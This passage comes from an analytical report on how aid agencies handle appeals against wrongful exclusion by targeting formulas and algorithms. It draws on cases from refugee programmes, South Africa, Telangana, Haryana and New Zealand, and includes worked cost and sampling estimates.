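2. Households appeal at a help desk, by phone or through staff who already know them. Staff bring the appeals together in one database and remove duplicates.
3. Staff look at which criteria each household would meet if its claims were true, and may take the likeliest successes first.
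4. The household updates its record. It reports a birth or a death at a registration site, while caseworkers confirm a disability or illness, visiting the home if necessary.
5. Staff apply the original criteria to the corrected record.
6. The two agencies approve any move to a higher category, for example through a joint committee, which also tracks the cost.
7. The household hears the result, ideally within a month and at most within two. It can appeal again only if its circumstances change.

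The agencies recommend answering appeals before cutting anyone's aid, and postponing the cut for households still waiting for a decision. This is the main advantage over the South African arrangement, in which applicants go without money until their appeal succeeds.

In practice, the timing varied. Mauritania and Niger dealt with appeals before changing the aid, while Rwanda and Uganda opened their appeals on the day the new system took effect. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes* (2024), a set of country examples, gives these results:

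| | Rwanda, 2021 | Mauritania, 2022 | Uganda, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals received | 1,926 in six months | 3,435 in three weeks | 27,039 in four months |
| Share of households outside the neediest category that appealed | 16% | 41% | 23% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 71% | 60% | Not given |
| Share of those households that moved up | 11% | 25% | Not given |

The bottom row is more informative than the success rates. In Mauritania, a quarter of the households outside the neediest category moved up once staff had corrected their records. If the reviewers were right, at least that share had been in the wrong category under the agencies' own criteria. The true share was probably higher, because 59% didn't appeal. Some of Rwanda's errors were simpler mistakes that staff made when they drew up the first distribution lists.

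Rwanda published its criteria in full, while Mauritania gave people only a summary. The agencies expect people to appeal less when they can compare themselves with the criteria, and the figures are consistent with that. But Mauritania also gave people only three weeks to appeal, and the agencies say a single short window attracts more appeals, so comparing these two countries can't separate the effect of publishing the criteria from the effect of the short window.

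Uganda's experience is a warning about staffing appeals. The agencies expected each caseworker to handle four or five appeals a day, or 80 to 100 a month, if households were easy to find. Even if all of the roughly 50 temporary staff had done only casework, they would have needed five to seven months to handle 27,039 appeals. The agencies also hired the manager for the appeals data late, and funding for the caseworkers was unpredictable.

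All four countries concentrated on implementation errors. For households that need aid but don't fit the criteria, the agencies suggest home visits with broader questions. They advise against letting people request a visit, because a large share of the refused households probably would. Instead, field staff and community representatives would refer families, a separate team would visit, and supervisors would check a sample of cases. The idea is sensible for a small camp, but it means that families can't start these appeals themselves and must rely on people who may overlook them.

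In Lebanon, the agencies have tried developing extra criteria for people who appeal. They assess appellants with a different formula from the one used to refuse them, a little like South Africa's appeals in 2021. But the process doesn't ensure that appellants' registration data are up to date, so a family refused because of a wrong entry may fail under both formulas.

### Who should decide

**People who know the family.** A village committee may know that the owner of the motorcycle is too ill to ride it, but it may also have chosen the original recipients. To deal with this, Niger had the committees sort the households, while agency field teams reassessed those that appealed. Households could appeal through community complaint committees, partner organisations' field staff or a WFP helpline. Community judgment isn't reliably better than a formula. In the Bangladesh study described earlier,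 neighbours identified fewer of the poorest households than the proxy means test did. Neighbours are more useful as witnesses to a particular fact than as judges of who is poorest.

Officials who can override an algorithm may rarely do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Critics blamed lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Staff also entered the answers, so some may have steered the score instead of changing the profile afterwards.

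Officials don't always defer to the algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool show wrong risk scores to the workers who screen calls about possible abuse. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. These workers could compare the score with other information about the family from the call and the county's records. A Polish clerk had mainly the questionnaire that produced the profile. An appeal reviewer who sees only the original data and score has as little to check the score against as the clerk did.

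It might help to have the reviewer judge the evidence before seeing the score. The reviewer would record that the motorcycle is unusable, estimate the family's situation, and then compare that estimate with the score. If the two disagreed, the reviewer would have to explain the final decision, whichever way it went. At present, reviewers often have to explain their decision only when they override the score, which makes it easier to accept it.

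Turkey's Emergency Social Safety Net, a cash programme for refugees that began in 2016, selected households by simple demographic rules, such as the number of dependants per working-age adult. A poor family that didn't meet the rules had no error to report, because the rules had been applied correctly. The programme later gave local welfare offices a small quota of places for households that the rules excluded but the offices considered vulnerable.

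A quota of discretionary places allows for errors in the rules themselves without the cost of reassessing everyone. But whether a family gets a place depends partly on how many others have come to the same office. Discretion also invites the favouritism that formulas were meant to prevent. Favouritism would be easier to detect if each office had to give a written reason for every place and publish how many places it had given out and to what kinds of household.

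**Independent tribunals.** A reviewer from outside the agency has no earlier decision to defend and no budget target to meet. This may partly explain why British tribunals reverse so many decisions that officials have already looked at twice. Independent review can be slow, and British social security appeals now take 35 weeks on average.

Independent judges are not enough. South Africa's appeals already go to a tribunal whose members, according to The Citizen, are professionals from outside the department and SASSA. They can't accept evidence that the original check didn't have, and even if they could, they couldn't examine every case. At a million appeals a month and 15 minutes each, the work would take 250,000 hours a month, or about 1,560 people working full-time. For people to review each case afresh, there would have to be far fewer appeals, which means fewer wrong refusals in the first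 place.

### Software as the reviewer

In South Africa, software in effect already decides appeals by reapplying a fixed rule. UNHCR and WFP ran a project from January 2024 to June 2025 to build software that automatically sorts appeals for follow-up. Sorting them by their chance of success under the existing criteria, as in step 3 above, gets aid to many families faster. But a family that the criteria wrongly exclude will always look unlikely to succeed, so the software would keep putting it at the back of the queue. Choosing a fixed share of cases for follow-up at random would still reach some of these families.

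Nevada's employment department announced in 2024 that it would use a Google language model to analyze the transcripts of unemployment benefit hearings and recommend decisions to the human referees. Claimants still get a hearing, so they can present new evidence before the model is used. The risk, as in Poland, is that a referee with a finished recommendation and a backlog won't go back to the transcript.

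For a system as large as South Africa's, language models could make a limited kind of fresh review affordable. An appellant could mark a deposit on a bank statement and explain, by voice or text, that it was their mother's sewing money. The model could check whether the statement supports this, for instance because the same amount left the account two days later, and whether it matches the mother's own record. That would answer much of the argument that the only alternative to the rerun is paralysis. It would also create new openings for fraud, since people could use the same technology to invent a story and forge a convincing statement to support it. The agency would therefore need to get the statement directly from the bank, which it already contacts every month.

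A cautious version would let the software approve appeals but not refuse them. People would decide every appeal the software didn't approve and check a sample of those it did. If an agency received a million appeals a month and the software approved a third of them, people would still have to decide about 670,000. An agency that couldn't afford this might let the software refuse some kinds of appeal, such as those that offer no new information.

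When an agency tests a model for reviewing appeals, the choice of test cases matters more than the choice of model. The test set has to consist of cases that people have decided afresh, with the bank statements and the explanations in front of them. The agency's past decisions may be wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a model is accurate. Software that refused every appeal would agree with South Africa's record about 99% of the time.

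## Finding wrongful exclusions that nobody appeals

Reviewers can correct a refusal only if somebody appeals it. In the invented district, 12,300 of the 15,000 wrongly excluded households never appeal, so even a perfect reviewer would never open their files.

Jerry Mashaw argued that appeals reveal only a small fraction of the mistakes in US disability insurance, and he thought agencies should look beyond appeals. As Daw and colleagues summarise his argument, fairness, accuracy and speed are properties of the whole system, and an agency secures them by continuously monitoring all its decisions. Mashaw called this "the management side of due process". Due process is the American term for the right to a fair procedure.

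One objection to relying on statistics is that they don't give anyone a remedy. If an agency cuts its exclusion error from 50% to 40%, a family that is still excluded gains nothing. US courts have held since 1970 that the state must give people notice and a hearing when it takes away their welfare benefits, however accurate the agency is on average.

An agency that accepts both arguments still has to divide its caseworkers' time between appeals and visits. In the invented district, 2,700 of the 4,000 appeals come from wrongly excluded households, so a caseworker who opens an appeal has a 67.5% chance of finding a poor family. A caseworker who visits a rejected household at random has a 21.4% chance. Reviewing appeals therefore finds more errors per case, but visits can reach the 12,300 wrongly excluded households that will never appeal.

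### Visiting a random sample

Suppose the agency draws 400 of its 70,000 rejected households by lottery, visits them at home and finds that 21.4% are poor. It can then estimate the total:

wrongly excluded households ≈ 0.214 × 70,000 ≈ 15,000

Another lottery would pick other households and give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much such answers typically vary:

standard error = √(0.214 × 0.786 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0205

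By convention, statisticians go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so that the range contains the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. Here the range is 17.4% to 25.4%, or about 12,200 to 17,800 households. The agency granted 1,080 valid appeals, so its catch rate is probably between 6% and 9%. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many visits. The size of the district hardly affects precision, so 400 visits would measure the percentage almost as well in a country with seven million rejected households.

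All of this assumes that the visitors judge every household correctly. Suppose instead that they recognise 90% of the poor households and mistake 10% of the others for poor. In a large sample they would report the equivalent of 13,500 households from the first group and 5,500 from the second, which makes 19,000. That is above the top of the range, and more visits of the same kind would only make the agency surer of the wrong number. If it knows the visitors' error rates, it can undo the damage:

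true share = (share reported poor − false alarm rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false alarm rate)

true share = (0.271 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 21.4%

To learn those rates, it would have to run the full consumption survey on some of the same households. False alarms matter most because, among rejected households, the better-off outnumber the poor almost four to one.

Some families won't be at home. If the visitors find 360 of the 400 and 77 of those are poor, the poor share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 19% (if none of the missing 40 are poor) to 29% (if they all are). Families who have left to look for work may well be poorer than average, in which case replacing them with neighbors who are home would make the estimate too low. The lottery also covers only households that the agency has on file. In rural Novissi it would have missed everyone who never managed to register.

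Interviewers can also use the visits to learn why the errors happened, which no programme seems to have worked out. They would find about 86 poor households in the sample and could compare each family's file with its house. If a quarter of the 86 had a wrong entry, the true share would probably lie between 16% and 34%. That estimate is imprecise, but good enough for an agency to judge whether correcting records could solve most of the problem.

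Governments already run audits like this on people they pay. According to Daw and colleagues, the federal agency in charge of SNAP checks random case files from the states, mainly for payments that are too high or too low. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development surveyed its clients in a similar way, and according to RNZ's *Fifth of beneficiaries paid too little, MSD survey shows* (2024), four in ten were not getting the right amount. Such audits can find families who get too little, but not eligible families who never received aid.

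### Checking every cancelled case again

An agency can recheck a whole batch of decisions that it suspects are wrong, and a court can order it to. The Indian state of Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards under directives that the central government issued in 2016. Poor families had used the cards to buy rice at about a fortieth of the market price. The activist S Q Masood sued because the cardholders had had no hearing, and lost in the state's High Court. On 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), ordered the state to carry out a field verification of every card cancelled under the directives.

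By then Telangana was checking cardholders with Samagra Vedika, a system that links up to 30 government databases. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) explains that names and addresses differ between databases, so the software uses machine learning to decide which records belong to the same person. Fixed rules then disqualify any family with a car, a regular job or a business such as a shop. The state cancelled Bismillah Bee's card in 2016 and rejected her renewal application in 2021, because the system had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Looser matching finds more real car owners but also produces more mistakes like this one.

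The court ordered a check of every cancelled card, but in practice the state checked only the people who applied for one:

| Stage | Number | Share of cancelled cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cards cancelled | about 1,900,000 | 100% |
| Applications for verification | 491,899 | 26% |
| Applications processed by July 2022 | 205,734 | 11% |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 0.8% |

These were still the latest public figures in January 2024. They don't separate the cards that Samagra Vedika flagged from those the state cancelled for other reasons.

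Among everyone who lost a card, the share wrongly rejected could be lower or higher than the 7.5% of processed applications that were approved, though the Pulitzer Center treats that figure as a minimum. People with a good case had more reason to apply, which would make the true share lower. But some families had moved or given up, and officials may have turned down valid claims, which would make it higher. Bee tracked down the real owner of the car with a charity's help. Officials agreed that the match was wrong but still refused her, wrongly claiming that her family's income was too high.

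The state had said that its software assigned a car or a house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. Even if that is true of the 1.9 million cancelled cards, up to 95,000 families could have lost theirs by mistake. Visiting 2,000 cancelled cardholders chosen at random would have been faster than a million doorstep checks, and would have measured an error rate of about 7.5% to within 1.2 percentage points. The state could then have decided whether to check all 1.9 million.

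Haryana, in the north, found far more mistakes when it reviewed its data. Its family database had marked living pensioners as dead, including 102-year-old Dhuli Chand, who rode to the government offices in a wedding procession in September 2022 to prove he was alive. The press coverage brought thousands of people to the district welfare offices, and the state opened camps to review the data. The chief minister later said that the state had stopped the old-age pensions of 63,353 people based on the database, and that 44,050 of them (70%) were eligible. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) could not establish whether data entry or the software's predictions caused the errors, because the government didn't answer its questions.

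Re-verification also fails if officials correct only one database. Haryana's family database changed Ram Chander's status to "alive" in July 2022, but another government database still listed him as dead, and officials kept sending him from one office to the other. His pension restarted after about six months. An agency that restores people without correcting the source of the error may remove them again at the next automated check.

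### Letting people register again

If registration stays open, a family the agency wrongly refused can apply again without having to prove, or get the agency to admit, that the first decision was wrong. Open registration also helps people who became poor after the last survey and people who never heard of the programme the first time.

Closed registration can make even a successful claim useless. Samagra Vedika had wrongly listed another woman, Maher Bee, as a car owner. In November 2023 Telangana's High Court said she was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued any. The state had gone about ten years without issuing new ones. It started again in 2025, and by July it was distributing more than 560,000, according to South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025). That is 36 times the number of approvals in the court-ordered check up to July 2022, though many of the new cards must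 have gone to families who had never had one.

Reapplying helps less when the same check decides the new application. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was screening new applicants with Samagra Vedika too. A family still listed as owning somebody else's car would have failed again unless an official looked further. The Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, says the department also ordered field surveys of pending applications, which could catch such errors if the surveyors were allowed to disregard the match.

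### Going to the people a model flags

Agencies can also use a model to look for people they have missed. Rental assistance usually goes to tenants who apply for it, often on a first-come, first-served basis. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, worked with researchers on a system that would instead use county records to find the tenants facing eviction who were most likely to become homeless, and contact them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes this as proactive outreach that helps distribute the assistance more effectively.

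Catalina Vajiac and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in a test on past records, the model did at least 20% better than simpler ways of ranking tenants. It would also have identified 28% of the people whom the existing process overlooked and who then became homeless. The county doesn't appear to have published results from a live trial, so it isn't known how many of those people would have answered a call, or kept their homes if they had received the money. Many might not respond, since fewer than a fifth of the elderly people in the Pennsylvania food assistance experiment enrolled even when offered help.

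A wrong prediction does much less harm here than in a selection formula. If the model flags a family that doesn't need help, the county has wasted a phone call. If it misses a family that does, that family can still apply as usual, unless the county has committed all the money to the people on the model's list.

An aid agency that wants to copy this needs data other than those it used to refuse people. Searching for missed families with the phone-data model that rejected them would find nobody, because the model has already classed them as not poor. Clinic records, school meal lists or reports of failed harvests might show what the phone records don't. Suppose that in the invented district a model using such data picks out 5,000 rejected households, and 40% of them turn out to be poor. Visiting them would find 2,000 wrongly excluded families, while 5,000 random visits would find about 1,070.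 But the 40% rate doesn't cover the 65,000 households that the model didn't pick, so the agency would still need some random visits to estimate how many families it was missing.

### New Zealand's suspended payments

In New Zealand, the authorities recently took months to recognise that they had wrongly suspended some people's payments, although people were reporting the errors almost from the start. Since March 2026 a new law has required the Ministry of Social Development to check about 330,000 clients a year who receive certain payments. Clients get a form asking them to confirm their circumstances, and the ministry suspends their assistance if they don't return it in time. *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (Ministry of Social Development, 2026) describes two separate causes of the wrongful suspensions.

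One was a gap in the law. Parliament had not meant the checks to affect the Winter Energy Payment, which helps pensioners and veterans with heating, but the ministry had left out the clause protecting it. When a pensioner's form didn't come back, the winter payment could stop along with the payment under review. This happened to 16,270 people.

The other cause was a backlog. The ministry had expected a third of respondents to report a change, but about 80% did. Staff couldn't process all the forms before the deadlines, and payments stopped for 14,450 people, many of whom had done everything the ministry asked. Some got the suspension lifted before their next payment was due and lost nothing.

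The software seems to have played only a supporting part here. According to the bill's explanatory note, automated decision-making would administer parts of the checks, and a Green MP blamed a system that sent out notices without enough people to deal with the replies. The system handled the winter payments as the law as written required, while the mistake in the backlog was to let a deadline run while a form waited in the ministry's own queue. In *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), the Public Service Association, the staff union, blames the loss of more than 700 jobs at the ministry. It also quotes the ministry's review on automatic emails that warned clients of a suspension and so brought more of them to staff who were already behind, much as redialling did in Missouri.

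The winter payment error could have come to light within days. According to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), a staff member asked why pensioners were losing the money on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began. Other staff and clients kept asking for three months, some of them through their MPs. Each time they were told that the system was working as the law required, an answer the ministry's review later called "technically correct". Senior leaders didn't learn the full extent of the error until 13 August. A formal appeal might well have failed too, because a reviewer who applied the law would have upheld the suspension.

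The press exposed the backlog. The minister, Louise Upston, told Parliament in late August that the checks had not wrongly cut any main benefits, then admitted under questioning that delays had "possibly" done so. Two days later the broadcaster RNZ revealed the suspensions, and the prime minister apologised, as Crimp (2026) reported in *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*. The ministry couldn't say how many people were affected because the information was in individual client files, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). Staff then went through 51,000 files one by one to produce the count.

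If the ministry had recorded the arrival of each form in a searchable field, a daily list of payments about to stop despite a returned form would have shown the problem in its first week. Staff could also have postponed those suspensions until they had read the forms.

Older automated errors have lasted much longer. The Ministry of Social Development (2016) announced that it had fixed a fault, dating from 1993, in its payment system for a housing supplement. The fault had affected the payments of 87,000 people, just over 41,000 of whom had received too little.

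### What a cluster of appeals can reveal

Many of the New Zealand enquiries came from pensioners who were losing the same payment for the same reason, a pattern that no single case could show. An agency can look for such patterns by comparing the number of appeals from each group with the number it would expect. In the invented district, 4,000 of 70,000 rejected households appeal, or 5.7%. A village with 300 rejected households should therefore produce about 17 appeals, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 25. If 60 arrive, something is probably wrong there, and a few visits may show, for example, that one interviewer recorded every earth floor as cement.

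The agency can then correct the entries of all 300 households, including the 240 that never appealed. To do this, it has to store the cause of each error as well as the result of each appeal. It should count appeals by interviewer, database, reason for refusal and date, because a fault that is hidden in one grouping may be obvious in another. Comparing villages won't reveal a fault that affects everyone, like the one in the Michigan software that falsely accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. To catch those faults, an agency has to compare appeals and overturn rates with earlier periods.

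Clusters show up only where people complain. An office that turns complainants away, or a region where the refusal notices never arrived, will look as if it made no mistakes. An unusually low count is also worth checking, as the Philippine programme's broken complaints database showed in 2016.

### Why appeals make poor training data

Each successful appeal gives an agency a labelled example of a mistake, which it can use to retrain its model. But a model trained on appeals alone would wrongly classify most refusals as mistakes, because appellants aren't typical of the people the agency refused. In the invented district, 67.5% of appellants are poor, compared with 21.4% of all rejected households.

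Differences in who appeals can also bias the model when it is retrained. Suppose two villages each have 200 wrongly excluded households, but one is next to the district office and the other is a day's walk away. If 40% of these households appeal in the near village and 5% in the remote one, and all of them win, the agency has 80 corrections from the first and 10 from the second. In this data, mistakes appear eight times as common near the office, so retraining will raise poverty scores there and leave those in the remote village unchanged. With a fixed number of places, the remote village then loses some of the few it had. People there see appeals achieve little and file even fewer, which makes the next round of training data more lopsided. Baumann's thesis classifies feedback loops like this, in which a model's effects on the world distort the data it later learns from.

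Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to cases from groups that rarely appeal:

weight of a case = 1 ÷ chance that such a household appeals

Each correction from the near village would count 2.5 times and each from the remote village 20 times, which gives 200 for each village. But this method requires the chances of appeal, which the agency can't work out from its appeal files alone. It also needs to know how many wrongly excluded households each village has, including those that don't appeal, and it can learn that only by visiting randomly chosen households. The method doesn't work at all for a village where nobody appeals, because there are no cases to weight.

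The random visits are therefore better training data than the appeals. Although 400 visits are too few to retrain a model with a thousand inputs, they can be used to test a retrained one. If the new model would have accepted 50 of the 86 poor households the visitors found, and no more of the other 314 than the old model had room for, it is probably an improvement. If it accepts more of the households that appealed but no more of the 86, it has only learned to predict who appeals.

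## Paying for corrections: reserves, back pay and wider coverage

After a household wins its appeal, the agency still has to enrol it, pay what it missed and, ideally, support it while it waits. Each of these costs money, and a programme with a fixed budget has to find it somewhere.

### What winning should bring

A successful appeal should lead to lasting enrolment. Telangana's High Court found Maher Bee eligible for a ration card when the state was issuing none. South Africa's agency rechecks every applicant each month, so winning an appeal brings one month's R370, and a similar deposit can cause another refusal the next month. An agency could prevent these repeat refusals by recording the reviewer's finding, for example that the deposits are the mother's sewing money, where the next automated check will use it.

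Approval doesn't guarantee payment either. Both sides in the case Twala decided accepted that 10–15% of approved applicants go unpaid each month. The state blamed teething problems and wrong bank details. *The pitfalls of poverty targeting* (Baduza, Howson and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of the approved grants in its survey went unpaid over three months, though the survey recruited only people who had missed at least one payment. Some respondents couldn't complete an identity check that requires a smartphone with a camera and a newer type of ID card. During the survey, a new law let the state cancel old pending payments, and some respondents said they had lost their money this way.

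Back pay costs an agency no more than a correct first decision would have. Suppose the invented district's programme pays each household $50 in ten monthly instalments, and appeals take four months. Without back pay, a household that wins its appeal gets $30 instead of $50, and the agency saves $21,600 across the 1,080 successful appeals. British claimants who win a PIP appeal get arrears, which matters when the average wait is 35 weeks. Mobile money makes it easy to pay a lump sum, as Novissi did with its comparison group. After their welfare scandals, the Dutch and Australian governments had to go beyond back pay and compensate people for wider harm.

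Interim payment is more expensive because some of it goes to people who lose. If the district paid all 4,000 appellants for the four months, it would spend $80,000:

| Who gets the interim payments | Households | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appellants who win, and would be owed the money anyway | 1,080 | $21,600 |
| Poor households whose valid appeals fail | 1,620 | $32,400 |
| Better-off households | 1,300 | $26,000 |

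The second group is poor, so money paid to it isn't wasted. But the offer would also attract better-off households with nothing to lose, and 5,000 of them would cost another $100,000. An agency can limit the expense by protecting only people who already receive aid. UNHCR and WFP do this when they postpone cuts for households awaiting a decision. US federal rules let a household keep its SNAP benefits if it asks for a hearing promptly, but it may have to repay them if it loses. That risk discourages hopeless appeals, but it probably also deters families with a good case and no savings. For new applicants, faster decisions may be the best protection. If appeals took one month instead of four, paying every appellant would cost $20,000.

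### When the number of places is fixed

The district's 30,000 places cost $1.5 million. Its 1,080 corrections add $54,000, or 3.6%. If the agency corrected half of the 15,000 wrongful exclusions, it would need $375,000, a quarter of the original budget. Its present reviewers reject 60% of valid appeals, so it couldn't reach that rate even if every wrongly excluded household appealed.

Reviews cost money too. A rough guide is the short household survey behind a proxy means test, which costs a median of $13 per household, adjusted for local prices, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*. Checking a document would probably cost less, and a home visit by a trained caseworker more. At $13 a review, the agency can work out how much to hold in reserve:

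reserve = appeals × (cost of a review + overturn rate × transfer)

reserve = 4,000 × ($13 + 0.27 × $50) = $106,000

Nearly half of the reserve pays for reviews rather than aid. The number of appeals is also hard to predict. If 16% of refused households appealed, as in the refugee programme in Rwanda, and the overturn rate stayed the same, the district would need about $297,000.

Without extra money, the reserve has to come out of the first round of payments. Setting aside $106,000 means 2,120 fewer places. In a simple statistical model of the district, about 37% of the households nearest the cutoff are poor, so roughly 790 of those places would have gone to poor families. The appeals then bring in 1,080 poor families, a net gain of about 290. Holding back a reserve is still better than enrolling 30,000 households and later removing some to make room, because nobody loses a payment they were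 counting on.

If reviewers know how much money is left in the reserve, they may treat it as a quota for approving appeals. To reduce this risk, the agency could keep the balance from them and have a separate office top up the fund. The agency should also set a date for paying any unspent money to the households just above the cutoff.

In Jordan's Takaful programme, correcting one family's ranking can push another family down the list. A family that proves its car is worthless may move up and still not rank high enough to get aid.

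### The South African budget cap

South Africa's regulations limit payments of the Social Relief of Distress grant to what Parliament appropriates for the year. The government estimated in 2022 that 18.3 million people aged 18 to 59 had less than R624 a month, according to *The consequences of National Treasury’s new conditions for social grants* (2025), a campaign briefing from the Universal Basic Income Coalition. The grant reaches about 8 million people.

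Twala's judgment contains two figures for how many people the budget covers. The organisations that sued said that the R33.6 billion for 2024/25 was enough for 8 million, while the judge wrote that the government had budgeted for 10.5 million. Dividing the budget by a year of payments supports the lower figure:

R33.6 billion ÷ (R370 × 12) ≈ 7.6 million people

The higher figure fits an earlier budget of R44 billion, when the grant was R350. Paying all 18.3 million people would take about R81 billion a year, so R33.6 billion would last five months. Even if every check and appeal were decided correctly, more than 10 million eligible people would go without the grant.

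The government has never had to stop payments because it reached the cap. By September 2024 there were 17.4 million applications, but approvals had averaged about 8 million a month since April 2022. The agency had refused the rest as ineligible. The Coalition says the cap forced the agency to keep approvals low by using flawed checks. Baduza and colleagues, also critics of the system, say it is unclear why approvals stayed level while rejections rose.

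Refusing people this way makes a shortage of money look like millions of separate findings about individuals. People who are told that they have another source of income have to argue about whether a deposit counts as income, when they could take the shortage up with their member of Parliament if they were told about it.

Wrongful refusals can also shrink the budget that would pay to correct them. The agency didn't spend all of its R36 billion budget for 2023/24, and the next year's budget was R2.4 billion smaller. In court, the state called the cap's dangers speculative because spending had never reached it. Judge Twala found that the money was left over because barriers had kept eligible people out, and he struck down the cap. The state has appealed.

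The National Treasury's best argument is about cost. According to Damons, the Treasury estimates that the changes the campaigners want would cost R93–139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose, and warns that the money would have to come from other priorities. The campaigners' lawyer objected that these were maximum figures without context. He said the R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of spending on social grants. That shows small increases for existing recipients are affordable, but paying another 10 million people at the current rate would cost about R44 billion a year. A permanent scheme would also need permanent funding in the national budget, and Damons reports that the grant currently depends on annual allocations.

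### Better prediction, more reviews or more places

Suppose the district's agency gets an extra $106,000. It could improve the formula, review more cases or add places. Researchers have compared the value of better prediction with the value of more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, defines a *prediction-access ratio*:

ratio = gain from slightly more places ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

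If the ratio is 5, more places are the better buy unless they cost over five times as much as the improvement in prediction. In the paper's simplest model, the ratio is

√(share of variation the model explains) ÷ share of people served

If a model explains 25% of the variation and the programme serves 5% of people, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. This result assumes that most people would benefit from a place and that the planner knows what each option costs.

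In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) measure success by the share of the neediest people a programme reaches, which is 100% minus the exclusion error. They found that better prediction helps most when the model explains almost nothing or almost everything. Most real systems fall in between, where a small increase in places usually helps more. They tested this on records of 553,980 spells of unemployment in Germany, using a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. To include three-quarters of the people most at risk, an employment office would have had to serve an additional 25% or so of all jobseekers. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer of those at risk than the full model.

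Their formula gives a rough answer for the invented district. In their model, a test that finds half of the poorest 30% explains about 21% of the variation in poverty. An extra 1,000 places would then reach about 370 more poor households, and explaining one more percentage point of the variation would reach about 160. Since 1,000 places cost $50,000, the extra point is worth paying for only if it costs less than about $22,000. Surveying all 100,000 households again would cost $1.3 million, but recalculating the weights from a survey the government already has could be much cheaper.

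Neither paper considers appeals, but the same figures allow a comparison:

| Use of the money | Cost per additional poor household paid |
|---|---|
| More places | $50 ÷ 0.374 = $134 |
| Reviewing appeals, 27% succeed | $50 + $13 ÷ 0.27 = $98 |
| Reviewing appeals, 12% succeed | $50 + $13 ÷ 0.12 = $158 |
| Visiting rejected households at random | $50 + $13 ÷ 0.214 = $111 |

The last row assumes that visitors judge every household correctly. Appeals lose their advantage over adding places if reviews cost more than about $23 each or if many hopeless appeals come in. The agency would also run out of good appeals, and could then reach more poor families only by adding places or making random visits.

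The answer also depends on what counts as success. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, by the same three researchers and Emily Aiken, uses survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate an aid programme. A typical programme in the simulation has data on 20% of households and pays $100 each to 5% of households. When the researchers measured success by the number of poor households reached, that programme already had the right balance between data and places, and a growing budget should pay for more of both. When they used the welfare formula from the Togo study, in which money matters most to the very poorest, much of the early budget should go on data. Reviews are a kind of data collection, so a programme that gives priority to the very poorest has more reason to pay for them.

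Spending less on predicting who needs aid can leave more money for places. Aiken and colleagues conclude from Bangladesh and Togo that phone data, though less accurate than a proxy means test, are more cost-effective when the budget is small relative to the number of households screened. Phone data are also faster to use: *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study in Afghanistan, estimates that training a phone model takes a few weeks, while setting up a survey-based test takes months or years. Where few people need help, it may be worth paying to find them. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), on preventing evictions, found that, after counting the cost of contacting people, targeted outreach reached far more at-risk households than untargeted outreach when those households were geographically scattered.

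### Paying everyone in a group

Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop ranking families and instead pay everyone at the times of life when they are most at risk, such as childhood, old age, disability and unemployment. These benefits don't depend on an estimate of income, so errors in that estimate can't exclude anyone. Its best evidence on cost comes from Development Pathways, which estimated that a modest package of child, disability and old-age benefits in Jordan would cost 280 million dinars ($395 million) in the first year, or less than 1% of GDP, rising to slightly above 2% by 2035. By comparison, paying Takaful's 120,000 households 40 to 136 dinars a month would cost 58 to 196 million dinars a year. Where money is short, Human Rights Watch would start with a narrower group, such as children under a certain age. It also wants more staff for appeals during the transition.

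The World Bank says it supports universal social protection, but as a mix of programmes that includes targeted ones such as Takaful. Its case is strongest when the budget is fixed, because money paid to everybody leaves less for the poor. The Bank estimated that Jordan's National Aid Fund had reached 62% of the poor, and the Togo simulations found that every selection method beat an equal payment to all. The cost of selecting people can change the result, though. In the invented district, $13 a household is a heavy expense next to a $50 transfer and a light one next to $500:

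| | $50 transfer | $500 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transfers | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Cost of surveying all 100,000 households | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Amount the poor get with the test | $0.75 million | $7.5 million |
| Amount the poor get if everyone shares the total equally | $0.84 million | $4.9 million |

With the small transfer, equal payments give the poor more money and leave nobody out. With the large one, the test gives the poor much more in total, but half of the poor households get nothing. A survey can serve several programmes for years, so a regular monthly benefit such as Takaful is closer to the second column, while a short emergency payment that needs a new survey is closer to the first.

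The Bank argues from a fixed budget, while Human Rights Watch wants governments to spend more. An appeals office can't settle that disagreement, but it can publish how many valid claims it turned down for lack of money, which legislators would need to know.

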